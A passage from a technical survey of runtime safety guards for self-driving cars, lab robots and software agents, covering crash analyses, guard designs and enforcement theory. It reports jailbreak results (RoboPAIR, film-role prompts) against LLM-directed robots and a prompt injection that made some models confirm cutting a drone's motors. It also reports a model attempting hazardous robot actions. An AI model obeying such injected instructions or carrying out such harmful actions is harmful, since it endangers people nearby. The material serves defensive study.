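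Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Even when the driver did not respond, the car avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing down gave the woman time to leave its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

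These results come from the system's manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at constant speed. According to the NTSB, City Safety could respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at almost 44 mph when the simulated braking began. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with the same model and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. City Safety would therefore very probably have reduced the harm, though 17 out of 20 is not a reliable estimate of its chance of preventing the crash.

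City Safety had its own sensors and its own way of identifying people, but Uber's emergency function depended on the Uber system's changing classifications. The fault that kept the planner from detecting the danger therefore also kept the emergency function from detecting it until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber resumed testing nine months later with both of Volvo's functions active. It had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. It had also removed the suppression, allowed hard braking when a collision was unavoidable, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph.

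In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Engineers had changed the software with this crash in mind, so the simulation shows that they fixed a known fault but provides little evidence about faults they had not yet found.

### San Francisco: a misjudged collision

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise. Cruise filed a redacted version of the analysis with a California regulator, together with a law firm's investigation.

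| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A fault monitor orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

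Exponent calculated that to avoid hitting her, the car would have had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision by estimating which part of the car had been hit and how severe the impact was. It estimated the point of impact from the tracked object's position just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying low in front of the car, and the lidar sensors used for this estimate could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

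The car would have made an emergency stop if it had detected a frontal collision with a person. Instead, it wrongly detected a side collision and chose a less severe response, an outermost lane stop, which moves the car out of active traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the location. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the collision.

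While pulling over, the car reached 7.7 mph and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

One of the car's rear wheels had turned by a different amount from the others. A monitor for mechanical and software faults classified the difference as a malfunction and triggered an immediate stop. The monitor did not need camera or lidar data to detect a problem, but it acted four seconds after the car had started to move again.

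### When pulling over is unsafe

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit or block emergency vehicles. But pulling over is safe only if the way ahead is clear and nobody is under or attached to the car. In runtime assurance terms, the car in the San Francisco crash was in the safe set for staying still but not for pulling over.

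Simulating the fallback before using it, as Black-Box Simplex does, would not have revealed the danger, because Cruise's data did not show a person under the car. The check must therefore allow for the possibility that the car's observations are wrong or incomplete. After an unexplained impact, for example, a guard could keep the car stationary until sensors or a remote operator confirm that nobody is underneath.

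How cautious this rule should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a few minutes, pulling over is the better choice only when the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 1,000. On a motorway, where a stationary car could cause a serious crash, pulling over would be acceptable at a higher chance.

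Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 installations of the software and describes an update that would have kept the car stationary in the San Francisco crash. Cruise estimated that the old software could produce a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At one such collision per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million miles is 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%. At one per 100 million miles, it is about 5%. One crash can't determine the rate, but it fits the higher estimate better.

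The update corrected a fallback for a scenario that Cruise now knew about. Driverless service produced little evidence of how well the update worked. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had not clearly told officials that the car had moved again. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road-safety regulator's investigation, states that Cruise has ceased operations and that none of its software is in use on public roads.

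### Guards that depend on the same perception

The guard for the taxiing aircraft could use satellite navigation to measure the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A car has to detect people, cyclists and other vehicles that are not on any map, and software usually needs machine learning to recognise them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, therefore argue that it is difficult to build a guard for a self-driving car without machine learning, the same kind of component the guard is supposed to protect against.

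Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, applied Simplex to cars by combining a learned controller with a simpler one that chooses speeds and directions to avoid the paths of surrounding vehicles. They proved the design correct, and it remained safe in simulated lane changes in dense traffic. But the simpler controller needs the positions and speeds of the other vehicles. On the road, these come from perception, so the proof does not guarantee safety when perception misses a vehicle.

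If the guard and the main system use similar perception, they may fail together. Suppose that each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If a tenth of each system's misses have a shared cause, such as a person lying on the ground at night, both miss about once in 10,000:

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

The shared tenth makes the combination about 100 times worse. Adding a third system with the same weakness would hardly help.

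Bloomfield and Rushby propose building guards in layers. A guard near the main system may use machine learning to perceive the road. Simpler or deliberately different systems check that guard, and the last layer consists of conventional components that engineers can fully verify. Each layer must rely less on machine learning than the one it checks. They also propose limiting a learned component to narrow operating conditions and requiring explanations of its outputs. Once the system has a model of its surroundings, conventional calculations and rules can check whether an action is acceptable in that model.

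City Safety could have been one such layer on the Tempe car. The fault monitor in San Francisco was another, though its designers had not intended it to detect a trapped person. Both examples show the approach's limits. City Safety worked only within a certain speed range, and it couldn't run alongside Uber's software until engineers had dealt with radar interference and conflicting commands. The fault monitor detected the problem only after the car had dragged the pedestrian.

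A conventional layer that brakes for anything solid in the car's path doesn't need to classify objects. But it will also brake for harmless debris, and hard braking can cause a crash behind the car. If three layers each raise one false alarm every 1,000 miles, at different times, the car brakes unnecessarily three times in that distance. Making the last layer less sensitive to avoid this reduces its coverage.

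Bloomfield and Rushby list layered architectures and assurance for learned perception as topics for further research, and they regard the choice between guarding a learned component and improving it as a matter of degree. Their argument is persuasive because it sets a realistic aim. A conventional last layer can guarantee a narrow property, such as braking for a large object directly ahead, but it can't guarantee that the car recognises every danger.

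### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, uses learned models to propose the car's path and speed, and a separate layer on the car checks each proposal. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, gave Axios a reason for not relying on one model: "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

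Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the layer as an independent, AI-based safety system that checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws. It acts as a backstop if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo does not explain what the car does after a trajectory is rejected. The car might choose another trajectory, brake in its lane or pull over, and the San Francisco crash shows why it matters which it does.

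Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a main model in which the same decoder produces the car's trajectories and signals for checking them. This raises a question about the layer's independence. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data, and another interprets camera images with a language model. Both feed the decoder, which also predicts what other road users will do.

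If the model fails to detect a person on the road, both the trajectory and these signals could be wrong. The separate layer might still detect the person if it has another source of information, but Waymo does not specify one. Lidar and radar make the car less dependent on cameras, but they do not by themselves make the separate layer independent of the main model.

The model also lists objects and road features in a form that ordinary software can read, which makes checking easier than with a system that turns images directly into steering commands. A simple rule can test whether the car could stop before reaching a listed object. Some dangers don't fit such a rule, such as Waymo's example of a burning vehicle on a road where the lane beside it is clear. A check of physical space and traffic law could accept a path past the fire, so the car relies on the language model to suggest turning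 round or taking another route.

Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, in a document that puts its experience at well over 100 million driverless miles. This is evidence about the whole car and doesn't isolate the guard's contribution, because a very good driving model with a guard that almost never acts could produce the same record as a weaker model with a guard that acts often. Waymo doesn't report in either description how many trajectories the guard rejects or what share of dangerous ones it catches.

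### NVIDIA's parallel safety stack

Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the version of NVIDIA's driving system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A learned system handles the whole task from sensing to driving, while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel and provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

NVIDIA describes the safety functions in its Halos software as deterministic and rule-based, so the same inputs always produce the same result. They include automatic emergency braking, collision warnings and lane departure warnings. Engineers can analyse such rules more easily than a driving model trained on data. But the same software layer includes a model that perceives the car's surroundings, and the rules are only as reliable as the information it supplies.

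NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers to "independent safety checks" on its learned driving model but does not define independence. Two stacks could run different software and still share cameras, computer hardware or training data. The table below compares the two companies' descriptions.

| | Waymo | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | AI-based layer that checks every proposed trajectory | Conventional stack in parallel with a learned driver |
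| Trigger condition | Broken physical limits or traffic laws, or a collision risk; no thresholds published | Rules within defined bounds; no thresholds published |
| Fallback | Not described | Automatic emergency braking; no account of how control passes between the stacks |
| Independence | Separate layer, but the main model supplies signals for validation | Parallel stack, but no details of shared sensors or perception |
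| Coverage | No figures | No figures |
| Interventions | No figures | No figures |

The CLA had the best overall score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, a European car-safety programme, tested in 2025. Its tests include automatic emergency braking and protection in a crash. The score doesn't measure how often the conventional stack corrects the learned driver or how often both miss the same hazard.

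The share of errors that both stacks miss could determine whether the design meets its safety target. In a document on testing before release, NVIDIA gives the human fatality rate as one per one million to ten million hours of driving, and notes that developers often aim for a rate ten times lower. Suppose the target is one fatal error per ten million hours, and a learned driver alone would make one every 10,000 hours. The guard can then miss at most one in 1,000 of these errors. If 1% of them come from perception failures that both stacks share, the guard misses at least one in 100. Fatal errors then get through at least once per million hours, which is at least ten times the target rate, even if the conventional rules contain no mistakes.

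## Laboratory rules and robots directed by language models

A laboratory's safety rules are mostly sentences written for people, such as the hazard statements for a chemical, whereas the braking limits in a self-driving car are numbers that engineers wrote for a computer. Before a guard can enforce a laboratory rule on a robot, someone has to turn the rule into a test on quantities available to the robot's software.

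Engineers can write safety rules by hand. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 such rules for robot arms in a chemistry laboratory, including one that an arm may not enter a device whose door is closed. A researcher there needed about three hours to describe the equipment to the software. Correcting the entries took another four hours, partly because one coordinate had a minus sign instead of a plus. Language models can do some of this work.

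### One rule from text to intervention

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, use a language model to translate written rules and ordinary software to enforce them. One of their examples is a rule for hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach, and it releases toxic chlorine gas when mixed with the acid. The rule passes through five stages:

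1. **Structured meaning.** The language model fills in six fields. The type is chemical incompatibility, the substances are the acid and the hypochlorite, and the actions are pour, transfer and mix. The condition is that the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance. The severity is high, and the intervention is to block.
2. **Link to objects.** Software looks up both substances in a registry and rejects the rule if it cannot find them. During operation, it also keeps a record of each container's substance, volume, temperature and capacity.
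3. **Executable monitor.** A compiler selects a ready-made check for material compatibility and fills in the details.
4. **Test.** When the robot's controller proposes a pour, transfer or mix, the monitor looks up the contents of both containers. It then checks whether either substance is on the other's list of incompatible substances.
5. **Intervention.** If one is, the guard blocks the action before the robot carries it out.

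Suppose beaker A holds the acid and beaker B holds bleach. The guard checks both lists, so it blocks the robot from pouring either beaker into the other. It lets the robot pour acid into a beaker of water, then updates that beaker's record for later checks.

Only the first stage uses a language model. The other four are fixed code, so a person can inspect the six fields before the robot starts, and they do not change during operation.

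LabGuard can pass, modify or block an action, but Yang and colleagues describe no fallback that brings the robot to a safe state after a block. Stopping is not always safe in a laboratory. Wattoo and colleagues note that if an arm stops while holding a volatile substance, a person could bump into it.

### Accuracy of the translation

Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts. They added paraphrases to reach 812 examples and fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on them. To see how the model handled unfamiliar wording, they trained it on three of the four kinds of source and tested it on the fourth.

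The best version had an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100 for identifying which actions a rule applies to. F1 falls when the model leaves out a correct action or adds a wrong one. An omission can make the monitor miss an unsafe action. For example, if the acid rule listed only "pour" and "mix", the monitor would ignore a transfer by pipette.

The model reproduced the exact condition in only 23% of cases, but this understates its accuracy because the same condition can be written in different ways, such as "temp > 80" and "80 < temp". The ready-made checks also supply much of the logic once the model has identified the type of rule, the substances and the actions.

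Unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of simulated episodes when monitors were compiled from the model's translations before fine-tuning, and in 23.8% after fine-tuning. Simple pattern matching, at 34.2%, did better than the model before fine-tuning. Because the 39.5% baseline already included a guard, the drop to 23.8% measures the benefit of better translation, not of having a guard.

A second test replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios through the compiled monitors.

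| Source of the structured rules | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 7 | 1 |
| Pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 41 | 7 |
| Correct labels from human annotators | 54 | 4 |

LabGuard missed 29 dangerous scenarios when it used the fine-tuned model's translations. Better translations could have caught 13 of them, but the other 16 needed kinds of monitor that LabGuard does not have, such as one that tracks heat from a chemical reaction. Yang and colleagues also report seven catches for a robot with no safety layer and do not explain them, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the totals.

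### Violations logged by the guard and violations found afterwards

Yang and colleagues then ran the guard in a laboratory simulator called LabUtopia. The robot controllers were neural networks trained on about 50 demonstrations per task using ACT, an imitation learning method. The table shows four of the 14 tasks.

| Task | Success without guard | Success with guard | Control steps with an intervention | Violations logged per episode |
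|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 94.3% | 95.0% | 0.12% | 0.3 |
| Pour | 50.0% | 56.7% | 0.31% | 0.5 |
| Heat a liquid | 33.3% | 46.7% | 0.29% | 0.4 |
| Clean a beaker | 8.3% | 15.0% | 0.42% | 0.6 |

The guard intervened in less than 0.5% of control steps on every task. Even so, a rate of 0.42% means about two interventions in 500 steps, roughly the length of an episode in the pouring test below.

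The robot succeeded more often with the guard on all 14 tasks, which is good evidence that the guard does not hinder it. The size of the improvement is less certain. Each result is an average of three sets of runs, and for heating a liquid, the variation between sets was about as large as the apparent improvement.

The guard logged the violations in this table, so the table counts only conflicts with rules that the guard had been given and could check. If the record listed a beaker of bleach as water, for example, the robot could pour acid into it without the guard logging a violation. There is no comparable count for the robot without a guard, because nothing logged its violations.

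In a separate pouring test, Yang and colleagues used a deliberately weak controller and checked the recorded movements afterwards. With the guard, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and collisions from 1.9 to 0.5. The robot's success rate rose from 10% to 40%, or from 3 episodes to 12 if there were 30, as the paper's summary of its tests indicates.

They call this later check independent of the guard. It can score a robot that had no guard, which allows a fair before-and-after comparison. But it applies the same compiled rules, so a mistranslated or missing rule affects both the guard and the check. To find such errors, they would need another source of judgement, such as a chemist who reviews each run.

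Most of the improvement in the pouring test came from a filter that limits the robot's joint positions and speeds. Used alone, the filter cut violations to 0.9 per episode and raised success to 30%. Its limits are fixed in the software and do not come from any translated rule, so the test provides little evidence about the value of translating chemical rules.

### General rules in changing surroundings

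Some rules are too general to translate in advance. "Do not harm others" forbids different actions depending on who is in the building and where they are. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which interprets such rules according to the robot's current surroundings.

One language model plans the robot's actions from a user's request. A second model never sees the request, so the user cannot talk it out of a rule. It reads the safety rules and a map of the places, objects and people that the robot has found, then writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that treats time as a sequence of steps. Its formulas use these operators:

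- **G p** (globally): p is true at every step.
- **F p** (finally): p is true now or at some later step.
- **X p** (next): p is true at the next step.
- **p U q** (until): p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true.
- **!p** means "not p", and **p → q** means "if p, then q".

If a person is standing in an area called ground_21, the model writes G(!goto(ground_21)), which means "never go to ground_21". For a doorway that the robot may pass through but must not block, it writes:

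G(goto(doorway_1) → F(!goto(doorway_1)))

At every step, if the robot goes to the doorway, it must do something else at a later step. Ordinary software turns this formula into a small machine with two states, "clear" and "in the doorway". The action goto(doorway_1) moves it to "in the doorway", and any other action moves it back to "clear". A plan passes if the machine ends in "clear":

- goto(doorway_1), goto(office_1) ends in "clear", so the guard accepts it.
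- goto(office_1), goto(doorway_1) ends in "in the doorway", so the guard rejects it.

Ravichandran and colleagues say the final stage follows the original plan as closely as the rules allow. Their published algorithm is cruder, returning the whole plan if it passes and otherwise replacing it with the safety constraints.

| Stage | LabGuard | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the rule | Language model, before operation | Language model, during operation |
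| Linking it to objects | Fixed code and a registry | The same language model and a map |
| Building the monitor | Fixed code | Fixed code |
| Judging the action | Fixed code, for each action | Fixed code, for each plan |
| Intervening | Block or modify the action | Replace the plan |

Because RoboGuard interprets rules during operation, it can respond to what the robot discovers. In one test, a user told a wheeled robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so the guard let the robot explore. When the robot found someone, the guard added a constraint that kept the robot away from that person.

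### RoboGuard's results

Most of the tests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A program called RoboPAIR wrote the strongest ones by revising its prompts after each failure. The harmful tasks included blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone.

| Request to the planner | Unsafe plans without guard | Unsafe plans with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
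| Request presented as a film role | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with access to the guard's constraints and map | Not tested | 5.2% |

Each attack had 210 trials on simulated maps. On a real robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without the guard and in none with it. Zero successes in 35 attempts is still consistent with the guard failing up to about 8% of the time. Both language models were versions of GPT-4o, which is now old, so the rates may differ for current models.

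The fixed code provably enforces whatever constraints it receives, so the remaining failures came from the model that wrote those constraints. For example, the model sometimes failed to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. When the model did not reason step by step, the share of unsafe plans in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

The robot completed every safe task with the guard on, but these tasks, such as inspecting a plant and counting chairs, were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. In one published example, the guard forbade the robot to inspect any hammer or drill on the map. That guard would probably have blocked a worker's request to find a lost drill.

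### Limits that need no translation

Some rules are already written as numeric limits. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let language models fly drones through a server that checks every command against a geofence and against altitude and speed limits. They tested the geofence on a real quadcopter in a netted cage by having a script send it a target 30 m outside the fence during flight. The server refused the command, and the quadcopter held its position and then landed normally. Refusing the command was enough because the autopilot keeps a quadcopter hovering when it receives no new command.

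In 110 simulated trials, language models were asked to fly an aircraft to a point 50 km away. The models declined in 48 trials, and the server's fence blocked the command in the other 62. With an older server that had no fence, the aircraft left the permitted area in 9 of 30 trials. The comparison shows that the fence works, although the 62 blocked commands all tested nearly the same case.

The same server had a second protection that did depend on the model. Before running a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors, the server sent the model a one-time code, which the model had to return to confirm the command. When Ramos Silva and Burke planted a malicious instruction in the input, some models returned the code and cut the simulated aircraft's motors. They recommend asking a person to confirm instead.

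A numerical limit can still fail if a command or a change bypasses the check. The drone's fence, for example, has no effect on commands that another control program sends without going through the server. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a chemistry laboratory, where an agent chose which samples to inject into a measuring instrument. The software automatically refused 12 requests, including an injection the agent requested before a researcher had enabled it to act.

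About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher wanted to raise it to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved limit, so the change went directly into the stored record, without the formal approval step. The agent used exactly 20 injections, so the change did no harm, but the guard would have enforced any number written in the record.

### Rules with more than one meaning

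The doorway formula shows how a translation can lose part of a rule. The model's stated reason for the constraint was that the robot "must leave immediately", but F only requires it to leave eventually. Replacing F with X would require it to leave at the next step of the plan, but would still set no limit in seconds, because a step can take any amount of time. Signal temporal logic, a related language, can express time limits in seconds.

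In other cases the sentence itself is ambiguous. "Heat the flask and stir it before adding the acid" might mean that both actions must come first, or only the stirring. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that one written requirement can have several plausible translations that are not equivalent. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes keeping the alternatives instead of choosing one early. A guard could then enforce the strictest reading or ask the person who wrote the rule which one they meant.

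LabGuard's accuracy figures may be too favourable on this point. Five annotators reviewed each rule, and Yang and colleagues revised any rule on which no three of them agreed, but real safety manuals contain sentences like the ones they revised.

### Objects and hazards that the robot cannot detect

A correct rule has no effect if it refers to the wrong object. In the RoboGuard example with the hammer and drill, the map contained a place called construction_area_1, but one constraint forbade going to "construction_1". If no place had that name, the constraint could never be broken. Another constraint happened to cover the construction area. LabGuard's compiler catches this kind of error for substances by rejecting names it cannot find in the registry.

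Transparent glassware and liquid surfaces are hard to detect with cameras. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise laboratory hazards and plan around them. People scored 87.3 overall for safety and the best model listed, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7, though newer models may do better. *Chemist Eye*, a camera-based monitor for laboratories with mobile robots, spotted 88% of possible hazards, such as people without protective equipment. At that rate, a monitor would miss about one in eight violations of a rule about safety goggles, even if the rule had been translated perfectly.

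A camera cannot distinguish hydrochloric acid from water by appearance. LabGuard relies on its record of what each container holds. That record is accurate in a simulator, but in a real laboratory someone could refill a beaker by hand without updating it. A barcode on each container would help, but scanning it would not confirm which liquid is inside.

The hand-written rules in the chemistry laboratory had similar gaps. A collaborator introduced 16 errors into the robot programs, and the guard initially caught eight. In one case the arm failed to pick up a vial and carried on without it, because the gripper had no sensor to detect whether it held anything. In another, the arm was high enough to clear the platform but the vial it held was not, and the vial broke. Wattoo and colleagues added the vial's size to the model and made other changes, which raised the count to 12. A simulator that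 checked the arm's whole path raised it to 13. The guard raised no false alarms.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Safety manuals leave out rules that people don't need to be told, such as not putting a knife in a toy basket, but a robot might need them written down. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a small robot arm and three household tasks with obvious hazards, including the knife example. The model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in four.

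The model could recognise the danger. When Grover showed it the same camera images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, its answers would have stopped all 15 harmful tasks and none of 15 harmless ones. The control program had only prompted it for the next movement towards the goal. Asking this question before the first movement is an easy way to guard against hazards that no rule covers, though three tasks are too few to show how often it would work.

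This check does not follow a fixed rule, so nobody can prove what it will stop. It can catch only dangers the model can identify, and because it runs before the robot moves, it cannot respond to hazards that appear later. Before the robot is used, engineers can analyze hazards and turn some unwritten knowledge into explicit rules, which a fixed guard can then enforce at every step.

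## Checking the tool calls of software agents

A software agent acts by calling tools. Its language model writes a structured request, such as "run this Python code" or "send this email to this address", and ordinary software carries it out. A guard between the two can inspect each request before it has any effect. Refusing a call is often safe because a software agent, unlike a moving vehicle, does not risk a collision while it waits. But the guard has to check the call before it runs, because nobody can undo a sent email or a permanent deletion.

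### Intercepting a call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such checks. The language is built on LangChain, a widely used framework for agents. A LangChain agent works in a loop in which the model reads the user's request and the results so far, proposes an action, and receives the result after the framework executes it. AgentSpec hooks into this loop before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes.

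Each rule has three parts. The **trigger** is the event that activates the rule, such as a call to the Python interpreter. The **check** is a list of conditions that must all hold. Together, these two parts form the guard's trigger condition. The **enforcement** is the response, for which AgentSpec offers four options:

- stop the task
- ask the user
- carry out a predefined action
- tell the model which rule its plan broke and let it plan again

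### A rule against deleting files outside a project

The following rule uses AgentSpec's syntax to keep an agent from deleting files outside its project folder:

```
rule @keep_deletions_in_project
trigger
    PythonREPL
check
    is_destructive_cmd
    !deletes_only_in_project
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

PythonREPL is the Python interpreter. The condition is_destructive_cmd, one of AgentSpec's examples, is true if the code contains a destructive command such as rm, which deletes files. The exclamation mark means "not". Engineers would have to write deletes_only_in_project themselves, as a Python function that returns true or false.

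Suppose the project folder is /home/ana/report, and the agent proposes to delete build/old.log. The function finds the full path, /home/ana/report/build/old.log, and returns true, so the second condition fails and the code runs. If the agent proposes to delete ../photos, the full path is /home/ana/photos. Both conditions hold, so AgentSpec pauses and asks the user. If the rule used "stop" instead of "user_inspection", AgentSpec would end the task.

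This function is hard to write correctly. If it only compared the start of each path, it would accept /home/ana/report/../photos, which leads out of the project, and /home/ana/report-2025, which is a different folder. A link inside the project can also point outside it. Code can build a file name while it runs, so the name never appears in the program's text. Wang and colleagues check that text, and note that analysing how data flow through the program would be more accurate.

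The action the guard checks must also be the one the system later executes. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the execution boundary as the last point at which a guard can still deny an action before it has an outside effect. If the user approves one deletion and the agent then changes the path, the approval should no longer count. Their design ties each permission to one exact action and allows a single use. In each of 100 tests, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded.

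Wu and colleagues treat **complete mediation** as a separate condition. It requires every route to a protected effect to pass through the guard. The rule above checks only the Python interpreter, so it would not stop an agent with terminal access from deleting files there.

### AgentSpec's tests, overhead and failures

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and wrote rules to catch the resulting programs.

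| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to run code | 422 |
| A rule flagged the code | 333 |
| No rule flagged the code | 89 |

In 58 of the 89 unflagged cases, the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Excluding these cases, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Of the other 31 unflagged programs, 22 belonged to one category, code that can leak secrets through side effects such as timing.

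The researchers also reviewed the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. About one alarm in six was therefore false, even though every instruction in the test was meant to be risky. The test included no ordinary programming work, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate in normal use. The agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, the category closest to the deletion rule, so the guard was not tested on that category.

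The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks, so the result mainly shows that the language can express such rules. It is weaker evidence about risks that nobody has described. AgentSpec also blocked every hazardous task in tests with a household robot, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 59% to 54%.

Checking the conditions adds little overhead. For code, it took an average of 2.8 ms, compared with 25.4 seconds for the agent's whole run. Asking the user adds a delay that depends on how quickly they answer.

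Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules from a tenth of the scenarios. Its rules flagged 87% of the risky code in the remaining scenarios. Some were too narrow, such as a rule to protect critical configuration files that covered only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. From a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

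### What a guard can enforce in principle

Guards of this type cannot enforce some policies, however carefully engineers write the rules. In the theory of enforcement, a run of a program is a sequence of actions, and a policy is a set of permitted sequences. A policy is a **safety property** if every violation happens at a definite point and no later action can repair it. "Never delete a file outside the project" is a safety property, but "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not, because a missing confirmation could always arrive later.

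In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only observe a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties. With any other policy, some violations never reach a point at which the monitor could detect them. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied more powerful monitors called edit automata, which can hold actions back and release them later. If a policy requires every payment to be confirmed, an edit automaton can enforce it by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives.

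Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this theory to agents whose tool calls are irreversible. The paper, from July 2026, uses three definitions:

- A **gate** decides whether to allow, block or replace each proposed call before it takes effect.
- A gate is **sound** if the calls that take effect never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes.
- A gate is **transparent** if it never changes a sequence of calls that complies with the policy.

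Ray's first theorem is that a gate can be both sound and transparent only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can compute whether the next call would break it. When both conditions hold, the gate blocks each call that would break the policy and allows the rest.

The proof of the other direction starts from a policy that is not a safety property. Some endless sequence violates such a policy even though each finite prefix of the sequence could still continue in a way that complies. A transparent gate has to allow every step of this sequence, because at each step the agent may be carrying out a compliant one. The gate therefore lets the whole violation through and is not sound.

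A daily payment limit illustrates the theorem. Suppose an assistant may transfer at most $500 a day to any one recipient. For each recipient, the gate stores the day's total so far, s, and allows a transfer of v dollars if s + v ≤ 500.

| Proposed transfer to Bob | Total so far | Total with this transfer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | $200 | Allow |
| $250 | $200 | $450 | Allow |
| $100 | $450 | $550 | Block |
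| $50 | $450 | $500 | Allow |

The gate needs a clock that the agent cannot change, or the agent could get a new allowance by moving the date forward.

The gate can't enforce the confirmation policy in the same way. If it allows the first payment, the money is gone even if the confirmation never comes. If it blocks the payment, it may interrupt a sequence that would have complied. Engineers can avoid the problem by requiring confirmation before payment, because that rule is a safety property, which the gate can enforce.

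Ray also examines whether software can check the rules themselves, for example to detect that a rule set can never block anything. No program can do this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. Software can check a more limited class of rules, in which counters only rise and are compared only with fixed limits. The payment limit belongs to this class, as does a rule that the assistant must send nothing after the user revokes its access.

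### Fixed rules and learned judges

The first theorem assumes that the gate has correct facts. The gate can read an amount or a recipient directly from a call. But a rule against emailing personal data to strangers requires a judgement about the text, which guards often get from a learned model. The model gives each call a score, and the gate blocks calls above a threshold. Unlike a fixed rule, the model can detect a danger in wording that nobody listed, but it also makes mistakes on familiar cases.

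Even a low error rate causes many false alarms when unsafe calls are rare. If an agent makes a million calls, 100 of them unsafe, a judge that detects 95% of unsafe calls and wrongly blocks 0.5% of safe ones would block 95 unsafe calls and about 5,000 safe ones.

| | Unsafe calls | Safe calls |
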